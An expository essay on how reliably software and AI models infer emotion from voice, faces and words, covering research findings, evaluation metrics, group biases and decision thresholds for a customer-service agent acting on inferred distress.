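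Emotions affect the body, which in turn changes the voice. The psychologist Klaus Scherer calls these vocal changes push effects. He contrasts them with pull effects, which come from social norms and the speaker's goals. A caller who has learned that companies give way to shouting may shout while feeling fairly calm. Another may be furious but speak slowly and politely because his children are in the room. Most emotional speech combines push and pull, so even a clear vocal signal may show what the caller wants the company to believe.

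Many things besides emotion change how a voice sounds. People talk louder and higher in noisy places, usually without noticing. A cold can make a voice rough, and climbing stairs can leave a person short of breath. Some people always talk fast. A listener used to flatter accents, or a system trained on them, may mistake an accent with wide swings in pitch for agitation. The man with the disputed bill might sound as he does because he is angry, because he is on a noisy railway platform, or because he is excited about a promotion.

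### How well listeners do

Juslin and Laukka reviewed 104 studies of emotion in speech. In a typical study, a speaker reads a short sentence several times, expressing a different emotion each time, and listeners choose the emotion from a list. The words stay the same, so any difference in the listeners' answers should come from the speaker's delivery.

Studies offer lists of different lengths, and a score of 60% means more with ten options than with two. Juslin and Laukka therefore converted the scores to a common scale:

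π = P(k − 1) / [1 + P(k − 2)]

The index π adjusts the share of correct answers for the number of options, so that guessing gives .50 and a perfect score gives 1. When speaker and listener came from the same culture, π averaged .90, which equals about 69% correct with five options. Across cultures it averaged .84, or about 57%, but that figure comes from only seven studies with 71 speakers.

Petri Laukka and Hillary Elfenbein's 2021 meta-analysis of 37 cross-cultural studies confirmed that people recognise vocal emotions from other cultures more often than chance, but do better with speakers from their own. In an experiment with eight emotions, Dutch listeners correctly identified the emotion in 47% of Dutch recordings and 38% of Korean ones, while Korean listeners did so in 43% of Korean recordings and 36% of Dutch ones. This advantage seems to come from the voices themselves rather than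 from prejudice or lack of effort. When another team varied both where the speakers came from and where listeners believed they came from, only the real origin affected accuracy.

*The expression of awe*, a review article, describes a more encouraging study of prosody. People in India and the United States heard speakers from five countries and reliably identified 12 emotions, and judgments in the two countries closely matched. Listeners can therefore recognize emotion in foreign voices despite differences in accent and local habits. Because of those differences, a phone company whose system was trained mainly on American speech should still expect more mistakes about callers from elsewhere, and should measure them.

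### Why anger and delight sound alike

Accuracy varies widely between emotions. Across cultures, π was .91 for anger but only .74 for happiness. In a test with five options, those scores correspond to about 72% and 42% correct. In studies of faces, by contrast, happiness is usually the easiest emotion to recognise.

The sounds themselves are part of the explanation. The table summarizes the typical patterns that Juslin and Laukka drew from their studies of speech and music. "Sharpness" is the share of the sound's energy at high frequencies, and "steadiness" refers to small irregularities in pitch, loudness and timing.

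| Emotion | Speed | Loudness | Pitch | Sharpness | Steadiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | fast | high | high, varied | high | unsteady |
| Happiness | fast | medium to high | high, varied | medium | steady |
| Fear | fast | low, except in panic | high, little variation | low | very unsteady |
| Sadness | slow | low | low, little variation | low | unsteady |
| Tenderness | slow | low | low, little variation | low | steady |

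Anger and happiness are opposite in valence, but both are high in arousal and they share most of their vocal cues. Angry speech was fast in 28 of 35 findings on its speed, and happy speech was fast in 22 of 33. Sadness and tenderness are both low in arousal, and in the table they differ only in steadiness. Consistent with this pattern, listeners often confuse sadness with tenderness but seldom confuse happiness with sadness. Speed, loudness and pitch, which are easy to hear and measure, mostly indicate how activated a person is.

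The cues to whether an emotion is positive or negative are weaker. Juslin and Laukka hypothesize that unsteadiness marks negative emotions, but say this needs more research. Unsteadiness is also an unreliable cue on a phone line, where lost fragments of sound can make any voice sound unsteady. Traditional telephone networks cut off sound above roughly 3,400 hertz, which removes some of the sharpness that helps tell an angry voice from a happy one.

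Researchers disagree about how much the voice reveals beyond arousal. Juslin and Laukka dispute the review by Russell, Bachorowski and Fernandez Dols, arguing that each emotion has its own pattern of cues, which arousal and valence alone would not predict. They accept that no single cue is reliable. Speakers can leave out one cue and exaggerate another, and listeners combine whatever they hear. This makes vocal communication robust for broad categories of emotion, but less so for the finer distinctions that some products offer, such as between irritation and frustration.

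### What acted recordings leave out

Actors portrayed the emotions in 87% of the 104 studies. Only 12 studies used natural speech, and much of that was fear recorded during aviation accidents. Acting gives experimenters clean recordings, the same sentence every time and a known intended emotion for each recording. *Sensing Emotion in Voices* notes that the standard collections include sentences made of invented words.

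Actors in these studies try to make the emotion recognisable. Callers often try to hide theirs, and may feel two emotions at once or one too mild to change their voices much. Researchers also sometimes discard recordings that don't convey the emotion well before they test any listeners. Few of the studies in the review clearly reported how much of this selection researchers had done.

There is less direct evidence that acting inflates accuracy than this argument suggests. Accuracy was somewhat lower in studies with natural speech (a correlation of −.24). This difference was no longer statistically significant once Juslin and Laukka allowed for other differences between the studies, but they had so few natural recordings that they could easily have missed a real effect. Listeners still did better than chance on natural speech, and at least one study that kept every acted recording got results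 about as good as the rest.

The bigger problem is that acted speech cannot show how often people who feel angry sound angry. In a studio, every "angry" speaker tries to sound angry because the experimenter asked them to. On the billing line, some angry callers will sound pleasant. A system trained on acted speech has no examples of these callers, and few of people who sound angry for reasons unrelated to emotion. A high score on acted recordings therefore measures how well the system recognizes deliberate expression, and the company has to find out separately how many of its angry callers express their anger.

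### Laughs, sighs and shrieks

Short sounds without words, which researchers call vocal bursts, seem to convey more about emotion than prosody does. *Mapping 24 emotions conveyed by brief human vocalization* (Cowen, Elfenbein and colleagues) examined how many kinds of emotion people distinguish in them. The team repeated the test with sounds from YouTube videos of people reacting to events such as hugs and magic tricks. According to Medical Xpress (2019), 88 adults judged these sounds, and their answers again fell into 24 shades of emotion.

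The YouTube sounds are a real improvement on recordings of actors in a studio, but the 24 categories still describe the emotions listeners perceived. Cowen said that such expressions are "difficult to fake". His later research gives some reason for doubt, because it shows that people can evidently make convincing sounds on request. In it, 4,031 people in China, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela copied sounds from 2,756 recordings, and a neural network still identified 24 kinds of expression in the copies.

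Vocal bursts, such as laughs and sighs, may help most with the emotions that prosody conveys least well. *Superior Communication of Positive Emotions Through Nonverbal Vocalisations Compared to Speech Prosody* compared the two for 22 positive emotions, including relief, triumph and gratitude, and found that vocal bursts communicated positive emotions better. If the caller laughs when the agent cancels the charge, the laugh is probably better evidence of his relief than the pitch of his next sentence. But a billing call contains few laughs, and a sigh could mean relief, boredom or exasperation.

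### Separating the tone from the words

Callers also express feelings in words. If a caller says "I'm furious" and a system reports anger, the system may have used only the transcript. That might be fine for the phone company, but it would not show that the system can detect anger from a caller's voice when his words don't express it.

People use both words and tone to judge a speaker's emotion, and can't fully ignore either. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which listeners were slower or had more difficulty when the two conflicted. In these experiments, tone often influenced the emotion they heard more than the words did.

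Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated how much each channel offers. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(E; A) = H(E) − H(E | A)

The information that audio carries about an utterance's emotion is H(E) − H(E | A), the uncertainty about the emotion before hearing the audio minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. In speech from television and podcasts, the audio carried more than ten times as much information about emotion and sarcasm as the text did. Television and podcast speakers are often performing, so the ratio may be smaller in ordinary calls. A billing agent can also use everything said earlier in the conversation, so it can get more information from text than a single utterance provides.

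To find out whether a system relies on words or tone of voice, researchers have to separate the two. They can keep the words fixed and change the delivery, choose words with no emotional content, or pair words with a conflicting tone. They can also give a language model only the transcript to see how well it can infer emotion from the words.

Fixed words still need careful handling, as *ProsodyLM* (2025) shows with a test of emphasis. In the sentence "And that to me was so exhilarating", the wording alone suggests a stress on the last word, so a model can be right without hearing anything. The test therefore compares the probability that the model gives to a word W after two different readings, u₁ and u₂, of the same sentence:

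log q(W | u₁) − log q(W | u₂)

The wording affects both terms equally and drops out. What remains is the effect of the delivery.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models, most of which accept sound, with nearly 8,000 multiple-choice questions. In one set, actors said neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with various emotions. From the sound alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right emotion 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It very often answered "neutral", the answer the words suggested. On sarcastic speech it scored 37%, slightly worse than giving the most common answer every time. The models did little better than guessing on laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, which people interpret well.

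Programs built specifically to recognise emotion have trouble with such conflicts too. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) found that accuracy fell across eight existing approaches when tone and words disagreed. In one of its recordings, a soldier leaves a loving last message for his parents in a terrified, shaking voice. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) gives an example in which a speaker says angrily, "Well done—now we're both trapped," and a system built on Whisper, a speech-recognition model, classified the speaker's emotion as happiness.

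### Hearing the tone and acting on the words

These tests require only a label, but a voice agent has to act. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) reports what four live speech-to-speech systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba did when a caller's words and voice pointed to opposite actions. In one scenario, a bank's agent had to confirm a transfer of $8,400 with a customer who sounded either calm or frightened. In another, a recruiter asked someone to help at a food drive, and the person answered "Sign me up" either enthusiastically or mockingly. In the third, an emergency dispatcher called back a person who said everything was fine, either calmly or while crying.

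The systems followed the words in 119 of 120 runs. They enrolled the mocking volunteer and ended the call with the crying person every time. Yet when the researchers played a single clip and asked whether the speaker sounded sarcastic, frightened or distressed, three of the four systems usually detected the tone. A language model given only the transcript detected no fear or distress, so the three systems must have used the sound.

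Telling the systems to pay attention to the voice helped in some cases but not others. When the bank's agent was also told not to approve a transfer on words alone if the customer sounded pressured, the systems stopped the frightened customer's transfer in 15 of 20 runs. Similar instructions hardly changed the results in the other two scenarios. With a milder instruction to pay close attention to how the customer sounded, OpenAI's system stopped three of five frightened transfers but also three of five calm ones, so it had become more cautious without responding to the tone.

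Computer-generated voices played all the callers, each condition ran only five times, and the systems now have successors. The voices were clear enough for five human listeners to identify every emotional clip, though the listeners also wrongly heard emotion in the neutral clips in 4 of 15 judgments. The experiment is still good evidence that knowing a system can name a tone does little to help a company predict how the system will respond to it.

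Researchers have proposed two causes, and both may be right. Most of these models started as text models, and may still rely more on words even after their developers added sound. The part that converts sound into numbers may also discard vocal detail before the language model receives it. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tests whether the fault is limited to one popular family of audio encoders or occurs more widely, using six models and 3,594 recordings in which the words and voice conflict.

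### "That's just great"

Suppose the caller on the billing line says "that's just great" in three different calls.

In the first case, the agent has just cancelled the charge, and the customer means what he says. His voice is quick, high and lively. The transcript looks positive, but a system that scores only the sound finds high arousal, which could be delight or anger. His words and the cancelled charge show that it is delight.

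In the second, the agent has told him that the refund will take two months. He draws the words out in a low, flat voice, as English speakers often do when they are being sarcastic. An agent that relies on the transcript classifies him as satisfied and closes the call. A system that scores only the sound may also miss his annoyance, because slow, low and flat speech is closer to sadness than to anger in the table above. His annoyance is clear only from the combination of cheerful words, a flat voice and bad news.

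In the third case, the agent has cancelled the charge and the caller is pleased, but he can barely hear over the bad line, so he shouts. The connection drops parts of his sentence and distorts the rest. The software receives a loud, high, choppy voice, close to the pattern for anger, and a rule that transfers angry callers sends him to a complaints specialist. Checking the connection quality before scoring the voice would catch some of these cases, but asking "Does that sort it out for you?" would catch most of them.

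### Which objections to faces apply to voices

The calculation about scowling customers also applies to shouting ones, but acted recordings can't supply the numbers for it. The complaint about short lists of answers applies too, since the listeners whose accuracy Juslin and Laukka reported picked from a list. *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a textbook chapter, describes a well-known comparison of English listeners with the Himba, a people of northern Namibia. Participants heard an emotional story and chose which of two sounds matched it, so guessing would have been right half the time. In *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations*, Laukka, Elfenbein and colleagues (2013) had Swedish listeners judge sounds made by actors from India, Kenya, Singapore and the United States, but they tested positive and negative emotions separately,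 so no listener could mistake anger for joy, the error a billing agent most needs to avoid.

Natural recordings don't solve the problem of knowing what the speaker felt either. It is safe to assume, as researchers do, that a pilot in a failing aircraft is afraid, but few situations are so clear. A disputed bill can make people angry, anxious or bored. Social rules affect voices as they affect faces. *When to Laugh, When to Cry* (Kamiloğlu, Manokara and colleagues, 2025) studied norms in four cultures about when laughs, sighs and groans are appropriate.

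Voices have some advantages over faces. Bodily arousal affects the sound of speech through a known mechanism, so even a sceptic about distinct emotions can accept that a voice gives some evidence of a person's level of arousal. Callers also have to speak to take part in a conversation, which supplies more evidence, whereas a face can stay still for minutes.

The agent can also compare a caller's voice with how he sounded earlier in the call. If his pitch and loudness jump just after the agent refuses a refund, his accent, lifelong habits and any steady background noise can't explain the change, because they were there before it. A new noise, such as a passing lorry, still could. The comparison needs some calm speech to start from, so it doesn't work if the caller is already shouting when the call connects.

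## What the accuracy of an emotion recognition system measures

Sellers of emotion recognition software usually test it by comparing its answers with labels from human raters. If a supplier tells the phone company that its system is 87% accurate, this normally means the system and the raters gave the same label to 87% of the test recordings. Nobody asked the speakers what they felt, so the figure measures how well the system predicts perceived emotion.

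### How raters' votes become the right answer

Engineers took this method from psychology. Campolo describes a 1969 study in which Ekman and his colleagues went through 3,000 photographs, kept some that seemed to show a single pure emotion, and asked people to match each to one of six labels. Engineers could turn this design into a training task for a machine with little change, because it already included the pictures, the possible labels and the correct label for each picture.

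*The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes a current example of this, a large collection of English podcast speech developed over ten years. The researchers cut about 6,000 podcasts into clips of 2.75 to 11 seconds and removed those with music, much noise or more than one speaker. They expected most of the remaining clips to be neutral, so they used emotion recognition software to pick the ones likely to contain emotion. At least five people rated each clip, choosing anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt or neutral, or typing a label of their own. The most frequent choice became the clip's label.

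No label won the vote in 48,180 of the 267,905 clips, or 18%. Researchers often leave such clips out of their tests, and *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) reports that the organisers of a 2025 competition did so. This makes the test easier because it removes voices that people find ambiguous, whereas a phone company can't exclude callers with such voices. The vote also hides disagreement in the remaining clips. A clip with three votes for anger and two for fear gets the same label as one with five votes for anger.

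The team first used online workers, but some labelled every clip in a batch "happy", and bots seemed to be taking some of the jobs. The team discarded 44,968 ratings and hired students instead, who received a weekly report on how closely they agreed with one another. Students who fell below a threshold had to practise on clips that the others had agreed on and they had rated differently. This is a sensible way to catch carelessness, but it also teaches raters to give the same answers. If one student correctly sensed that a speaker who seemed cheerful was miserable and the others didn't, the training would have pushed that student towards the others' answer.

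### Accuracy, F1, agreement and calibration

A system can be accurate on average and still fail on the emotions that matter most. Suppose listeners label 1,000 billing calls, and the system then scores the same calls:

| Listeners' label | System: neutral | System: angry | System: afraid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 760 | 38 | 2 | 800 |
| Angry | 48 | 110 | 2 | 160 |
| Afraid | 22 | 14 | 4 | 40 |

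The system matches the listeners on 874 calls, so it is 87% accurate. A program that answered "neutral" every time would be 80% accurate. The system identified four of the 40 callers who sounded afraid, a hit rate of 10%, and labelled 14 others in that group angry.

The F1 score exposes this kind of failure. It combines the hit rate with precision, the share of the system's alarms that are correct:

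F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

The system labelled eight callers afraid and was right about four, so its precision for fear is 50%. Its F1 is 0.17 for fear, 0.68 for anger and 0.93 for neutral. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, as *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024) explains, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. Here it is 0.59, much lower than the system's 87% accuracy.

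Raters' agreement with one another needs a similar correction, because two people who label most calls neutral will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each call 80% of recordings neutral and 20% angry, they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is only 0.38. For the main emotion labels in MSP-Podcast, kappa is 0.41, which Busso and colleagues consider high for natural speech with eight labels.

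Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with numerical ratings and varying numbers of raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) cites 0.667 as the suggested minimum for a reliable collection. MSP-Podcast reaches 0.51 for valence and 0.44 for arousal. Each label averages five or more ratings, which makes it more reliable than these figures suggest, but it still summarizes the opinions of raters who disagreed.

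An agent that acts on probabilities also needs them to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predictions are correct. For example, a system might rate 200 callers as about 70% likely to be angry. If listeners say that 140 of them sound angry, the system is well calibrated for perceived anger. If only 90 of the 200 callers say they were angry, the same scores overstate felt anger by 25 percentage points. A supplier can therefore truthfully describe its probabilities as well calibrated and still mislead a customer who wants to know what callers feel.

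### Results on natural speech

The best public comparison of systems for natural speech is a challenge that used MSP-Podcast and was held with the 2025 Interspeech conference. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*, the organisers' summary, reports that it attracted 93 research teams. The emotion-label test had 400 clips for each of the eight labels, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

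*MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which combined 14 models. All of them used the sound, and nearly all also used an automatic transcript. The system was the best of those from 93 teams, but it matched the raters' label on less than half of the clips (43%). Its macro-F1 was 0.43, which is far better than guessing and a clear advance on an earlier challenge, whose winners reached about 0.35.

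Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) finished in the top three of the challenge they describe in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*. In their own trials, on data where neutral and happy clips were common, their best combination was 57% accurate but had a macro-F1 of 0.43, and a seller could advertise either figure.

Real calls don't contain equal numbers of frightened, contemptuous and neutral people. Busso and colleagues built another test set that is closer to ordinary talk, using every suitable clip from 117 podcasts without selecting for emotion. Their best baseline system had a macro-F1 of 0.36 on the balanced set and 0.21 on this one. It matched the raters on 28% of these clips, while a program that always answered "neutral" would have matched them on at least 46%. The raters also agreed with each other less,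 with a kappa of 0.29 compared with 0.51 for the balanced set. The phone company should expect its calls to resemble the podcast set but to be harder to classify, because they come over a phone line and Busso and colleagues had filtered out noisy recordings.

Both leading teams improved their systems by training on the full split of listeners' votes, such as 60% anger and 40% fear, which let them use clips that had no winning label. When Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues trained their models on the winning label alone, macro-F1 fell by 8% on average. A system trained on the split estimates perceived emotion more faithfully because its output can reflect disagreement among listeners. But neither paper reports calibration, so neither shows whether an agent could rely on the system's probabilities.

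### Results on faces and video

General-purpose AI models can now answer questions about the emotions in a video. *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, partly on what the people in a clip were expressing. With a single clip, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 70% of the questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 67%, both from the pictures alone. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, which also received the sound, scored 68%. When the models had to compare two clips, the best scored 55%. Guessing would have scored 40% on either task.

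The models did fairly well at rating people's emotions on scales. Qwen3-Omni's estimates correlated with human ratings at about 0.76 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. If the phone company only wants to know whether a customer on a video call looks pleased or displeased, a general-purpose model's judgment may already be close to an observer's.

Some features of the test probably raise the models' scores. Many of the clips come from films and television, where actors want the audience to understand them. About half the clips in the larger part of the collection are easy cases, chosen because the picture and the sound agree. GPT-5.4 also helped draft the emotion labels that the researchers scored it against, and its biases may remain in those labels even though people checked them. Newer versions of the models may do better, but a higher score would still mean closer agreement with observers.

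### Tests against people's own reports

Far fewer researchers have compared a system's predictions with what people said they felt. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on the observers' labels in MSP-Podcast, then tested them on two other collections in which the speakers had rated themselves. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient:

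CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / [σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²]

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ratings, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each set. Identical ratings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Ratings that rise and fall together score lower if one set is consistently higher than the other.

In one dataset, people spoke unscripted for about two minutes and then rated their own arousal and valence. A voice-only model's ratings of arousal agreed with observers' ratings at 0.48, but with the speakers' own at only 0.03. For valence, the figures were 0.42 and 0.26, and the best model of any kind reached about 0.35 with the speakers. The observers' ratings didn't agree with the speakers' on arousal (−0.04) and agreed only moderately on valence (0.30), so the model had learned to reproduce the observers' ratings, including their errors.

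The arousal result is surprising because bodily arousal changes the voice through a known mechanism. One rating for two minutes of speech may be too coarse to show the link. People may also judge their own arousal badly, or feel agitated without much change in their breathing and muscles. Whatever the reason, a highly activated voice gives an agent weaker evidence that the caller would describe himself as worked up than the mechanism would suggest.

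Agreement was much higher in the second collection, at 0.53 for arousal and 0.42 for valence with the voice model. But the speakers were acting, and they rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which put them partly in the position of observers.

Emotion recognition from faces has done badly in comparable tests. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people in a moving simulator of a self-driving car. The participants turned a knob throughout the ride to show how comfortable they felt, and their comfort dropped when the car cornered and braked hard, especially if a pedestrian was crossing. The software could analyse 24 of the faces. Fifteen showed no detectable reaction to the critical moment, and the software labelled the expressions on eight of the other nine "happy". Fear was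 never the leading label. Real danger might have produced clearer expressions, since the participants knew they were in a simulator, but they still reported measurable discomfort.

*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the situation of an AI agent. Twenty people each had two conversations of about five minutes with a talking robot and said afterwards what they had felt. For the emotions on the face software's list, its labels matched people's reports 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The software labelled people disgusted or angry in 25 of the 40 conversations. Of the eight people who said they had felt attentive, it labelled five disgusted. The researchers call this a "poker face" effect and explain that people concentrate when they talk to a machine, which lowers their brows.

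A language model that read the participants' words matched their reports 45% of the time. Answering "happiness" every time would have scored 35%, because 14 of the 40 reports were of happiness. The model recognised only three of the 17 reports of calm or attention. It also tended to confuse the emotion in a story with the speaker's current one, giving a negative emotion when someone who felt at ease described a past fright. It could make the same mistake with a caller who says "I was furious when I opened the bill" but has since calmed down.

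*Saliency-guided Emotion Modeling* (2025) found that viewers' faces during a video didn't match the ratings they gave afterwards, and suggests that the faces may have been the more reliable record of what they felt while watching. It recommends asking people to rate their feelings continuously, as the drivers did with the knob. In the driving study, however, faces didn't reliably match even the continuous ratings.

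### Errors that differ between groups

A system can also have good average accuracy but fail for some groups of people. In 2018 Lauren Rhue tested two commercial services on photographs of professional basketball players. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones. Face++ scored Black players as angrier even when they smiled as much as white players, and Microsoft's service scored them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. The companies have since changed or withdrawn these products, so Rhue's figures are not error rates for products on sale now.

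Later studies suggest that emotion recognition may also be less accurate for other groups. Eugenia Kim and colleagues tested four commercial face systems in 2021, and all four were most accurate with young adults and least accurate with older ones. Age may have contributed to the poor result with the talking robot, whose users averaged 55 years old. The software in the driving study couldn't read eight faces at all, in some cases because of glasses, a lowered head or skin tone. If a seller calculates accuracy only from the faces its system could read, the figure leaves such people out.

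A speaker's accent can cause an emotion recognition system to misread the words as well as the tone. Allison Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 that five speech recognition systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers in the United States and 19% for white speakers. The strongest emotion systems rely partly on an automatic transcript, so these errors may affect them too.

The way researchers define a normal expression can lead to errors for autistic people and people with facial paralysis. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dominic Trevisan and colleagues found that autistic people make facial expressions less often and for less time than others do, which a system may mistake for a lack of feeling. Diego Guarin and colleagues showed in 2020 that software places facial landmarks less accurately when one side of the face is paralysed, and that training on patients' faces reduces the error. Neither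 study shows how often current products misread the emotions of customers in either group.

Testing each group separately helps only if the labels are fair. Suppose raters tend to hear a certain accent as angry. A system that learns the same prejudice will match their labels, so it will appear equally accurate for every accent. The phone company would discover the problem only by asking some callers how they felt and comparing the false-alarm rates for each group.

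### What context, personal baselines and other channels add

Defenders of emotion recognition can fairly object that many of these tests leave out information that a person would use. A human agent knows what the call is about, may have spoken to the customer before, and hears words and tone together.

Some of the best evidence is for using context. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate how much each statement mattered personally to the speaker. In the unscripted collection, a language model's estimates of valence (whether a feeling is pleasant) agreed with the speakers' own at 0.80 for the statements that mattered most, and hardly agreed at all for those that mattered least. This is encouraging for the phone company, because a disputed bill matters to the person paying it. But the researchers checked only a tenth of the ratings of personal significance by hand, and valence is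 so basic that the agent could guess a man who has been charged twice is displeased without measuring anything.

A personal baseline replaces the question "Is this voice high?" with "Is this voice high for him?" The usual calculation is

z = (current value − the person's average) / the person's standard deviation

Suppose one caller's pitch averages 200 hertz, with a standard deviation of 20, and he is now speaking at 210. His z is 0.5, which is not unusual. Another caller averages 120 hertz, with a standard deviation of 10, and is now speaking at 160, so his z is 4. A rule based only on absolute pitch would flag the first caller, who is speaking normally. Comparing people with themselves probably explains part of the strong results in the study of tennis players. But although a baseline can show that a caller's voice has changed, it can't show why.

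Combining channels helps too, though often modestly. When Feng and colleagues added the transcript to a model that used only sound, macro-F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.40. How much each channel contributes depends on the speech, and in a billing call the words will usually contribute more than the sound. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (Combei, 2025) found that words alone could match or beat the sound. In *SpeechSense* (2026), where the wording was neutral and only the tone revealed the speaker's attitude, trained models given the recordings had F1 scores of 53% to 57%, while models given the text scored 20% to 22%.

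Signals from the body may add more information. In the driving simulator, a model that used skin conductance and the car's motion tracked participants' reported sense of risk well. But the car's motion is again context, and few callers disputing a charge would wear the electrodes needed to measure skin conductance.

Human judges are also unreliable, so a company choosing between software and staff should compare the two. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' reports of their own emotions in customer-service conversations with the labels that three outside readers gave the same messages. Agreement was low, with an average alpha of 0.21. Some customers said they were annoyed in messages that a reader considered neutral. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared human and machine labels of written posts with the labels the posts' writers gave, and found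 that language models labelled more consistently than people did. Consistency makes a system's mistakes easier to find and correct, but the system can also repeat one mistake on every call, whereas human agents will make different ones.

### HireVue, Microsoft and what companies sell now

Criticism of this kind has changed some products. HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, used to score applicants partly on their facial movements. In January 2021, after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, the company announced that it had stopped. It said its research showed that visual analysis now added little to the analysis of what applicants said. It continued to score their answers.

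By 2021 Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, was publicly criticising the industry's claims about reading people's intentions from their faces, as Biometric Update's *Another wet blanket on heated claims about emotion recognition* reported. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw emotion inference from its face service, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and the difficulty of generalising the link between expressions and feelings across regions and groups.

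Companies can still buy such measurements, for example from Hume AI. A developer can instead show a general-purpose model a video of a customer and ask whether the customer looks angry, much as Gao and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. The model will usually answer, but the developer will have to measure how often it is wrong about the company's own customers.

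## How sure an agent must be before it acts

Suppose the phone company asked a sample of callers how they felt, and found that its software flags 70% of the callers who are distressed and 15% of those who aren't. The chance that a flagged caller is distressed also depends on how many callers are distressed overall, so these two rates alone don't show that a flagged caller is probably distressed.

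### How many flagged callers are distressed

Suppose 100 of every 2,000 callers are distressed, and the software flags 70 of them. It also flags 15% of the other 1,900, which is 285 people. Only 70 of the 355 flagged callers, or about 20%, are distressed.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. Write D for "distressed" and F for "flagged". The share of callers who are both can be worked out from either direction:

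P(D and F) = P(F | D) × P(D) = P(D | F) × P(F)

Dividing by P(F), and counting the flagged callers as the distressed ones plus the others, gives

P(D | F) = P(F | D) P(D) / [P(F | D) P(D) + P(F | not D) P(not D)]

With the company's numbers, this is (0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95), or 0.20. The numerator is the share of callers who are distressed and flagged, and the denominator is the share who are flagged, whether or not they are distressed.

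The flag is still informative. It raises the probability that a caller is distressed from 5% to 20%, and fewer than 2% of callers without a flag are distressed. Reducing false alarms would raise that 20% more than catching more of the distressed callers would, because callers who aren't distressed outnumber the others by 19 to 1. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 5% would raise it to 42%, while a hit rate of 100% would raise it only to 26%. The same software's flags would also be right much more often on a line for customers who have fallen behind on their bills. If 20% of those callers are distressed, 54% of the flags would be right.

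### When acting is worth the risk

Whether 20% is enough depends on what the agent does next. Let b be the benefit of acting when the caller is distressed and h the harm of acting when he isn't, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that he is distressed, the expected value of acting is

p × b − (1 − p) × h

This is positive when

p > h / (h + b)

Speaking more slowly helps a distressed caller and delays anyone else by a few seconds. If the benefit to a distressed caller (b) is 9 and the harm to anyone else (h) is 1, the threshold is 10%, and the probability that a flagged caller is distressed is above it. The agent could also end the call so that a specialist can ring back, or mark the customer's record as "vulnerable". A caller who was never distressed then cannot settle the bill that day, or carries a label that later agents will act on. If b is 10 and h is 40, the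 threshold is 80%, and the same probability is far below it.

Someone has to choose values for the harm (h) and the benefit (b), but the people affected have only occasionally been asked. *Challenges in Providing Automatic Affective Feedback in Instant Messaging Applications* (2017) describes an app that coloured chat messages by inferred emotion. Users rated the harm of wrong colours at 0.85 and the help from right ones at 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 4. Using those ratings as h and b gives a threshold of about 25%, so even a fairly poor classifier was worth having for that purpose.

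A company can get a convenient answer by counting only its own costs. Marking a record wrongly costs the phone company almost nothing, so it might set h at 1 instead of 40. The threshold for marking the record would then drop from 80% to 9%, and the flag would seem to justify marking it.

### Asking the caller

The agent can also ask the user. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that the classic analysis of software that shares control with its user already included three options: doing nothing, starting a dialogue and acting automatically. *Value of Information* (2026) states that, in choosing among these, an agent should ask a question only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the burden of asking.

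Suppose a question costs c in time and annoyance, and the caller answers it accurately. The agent then acts only when acting is right, so asking is worth p × b − c. That beats acting at once if c is less than (1 − p) × h, and beats doing nothing if c is less than p × b. With c = 1 and p = 20%, the options compare as follows:

| Response | b | h | Threshold | Act now | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
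| Speak more slowly | 9 | 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| End the call or mark the record | 10 | 40 | 80% | −30 | 1.0 | 0 |

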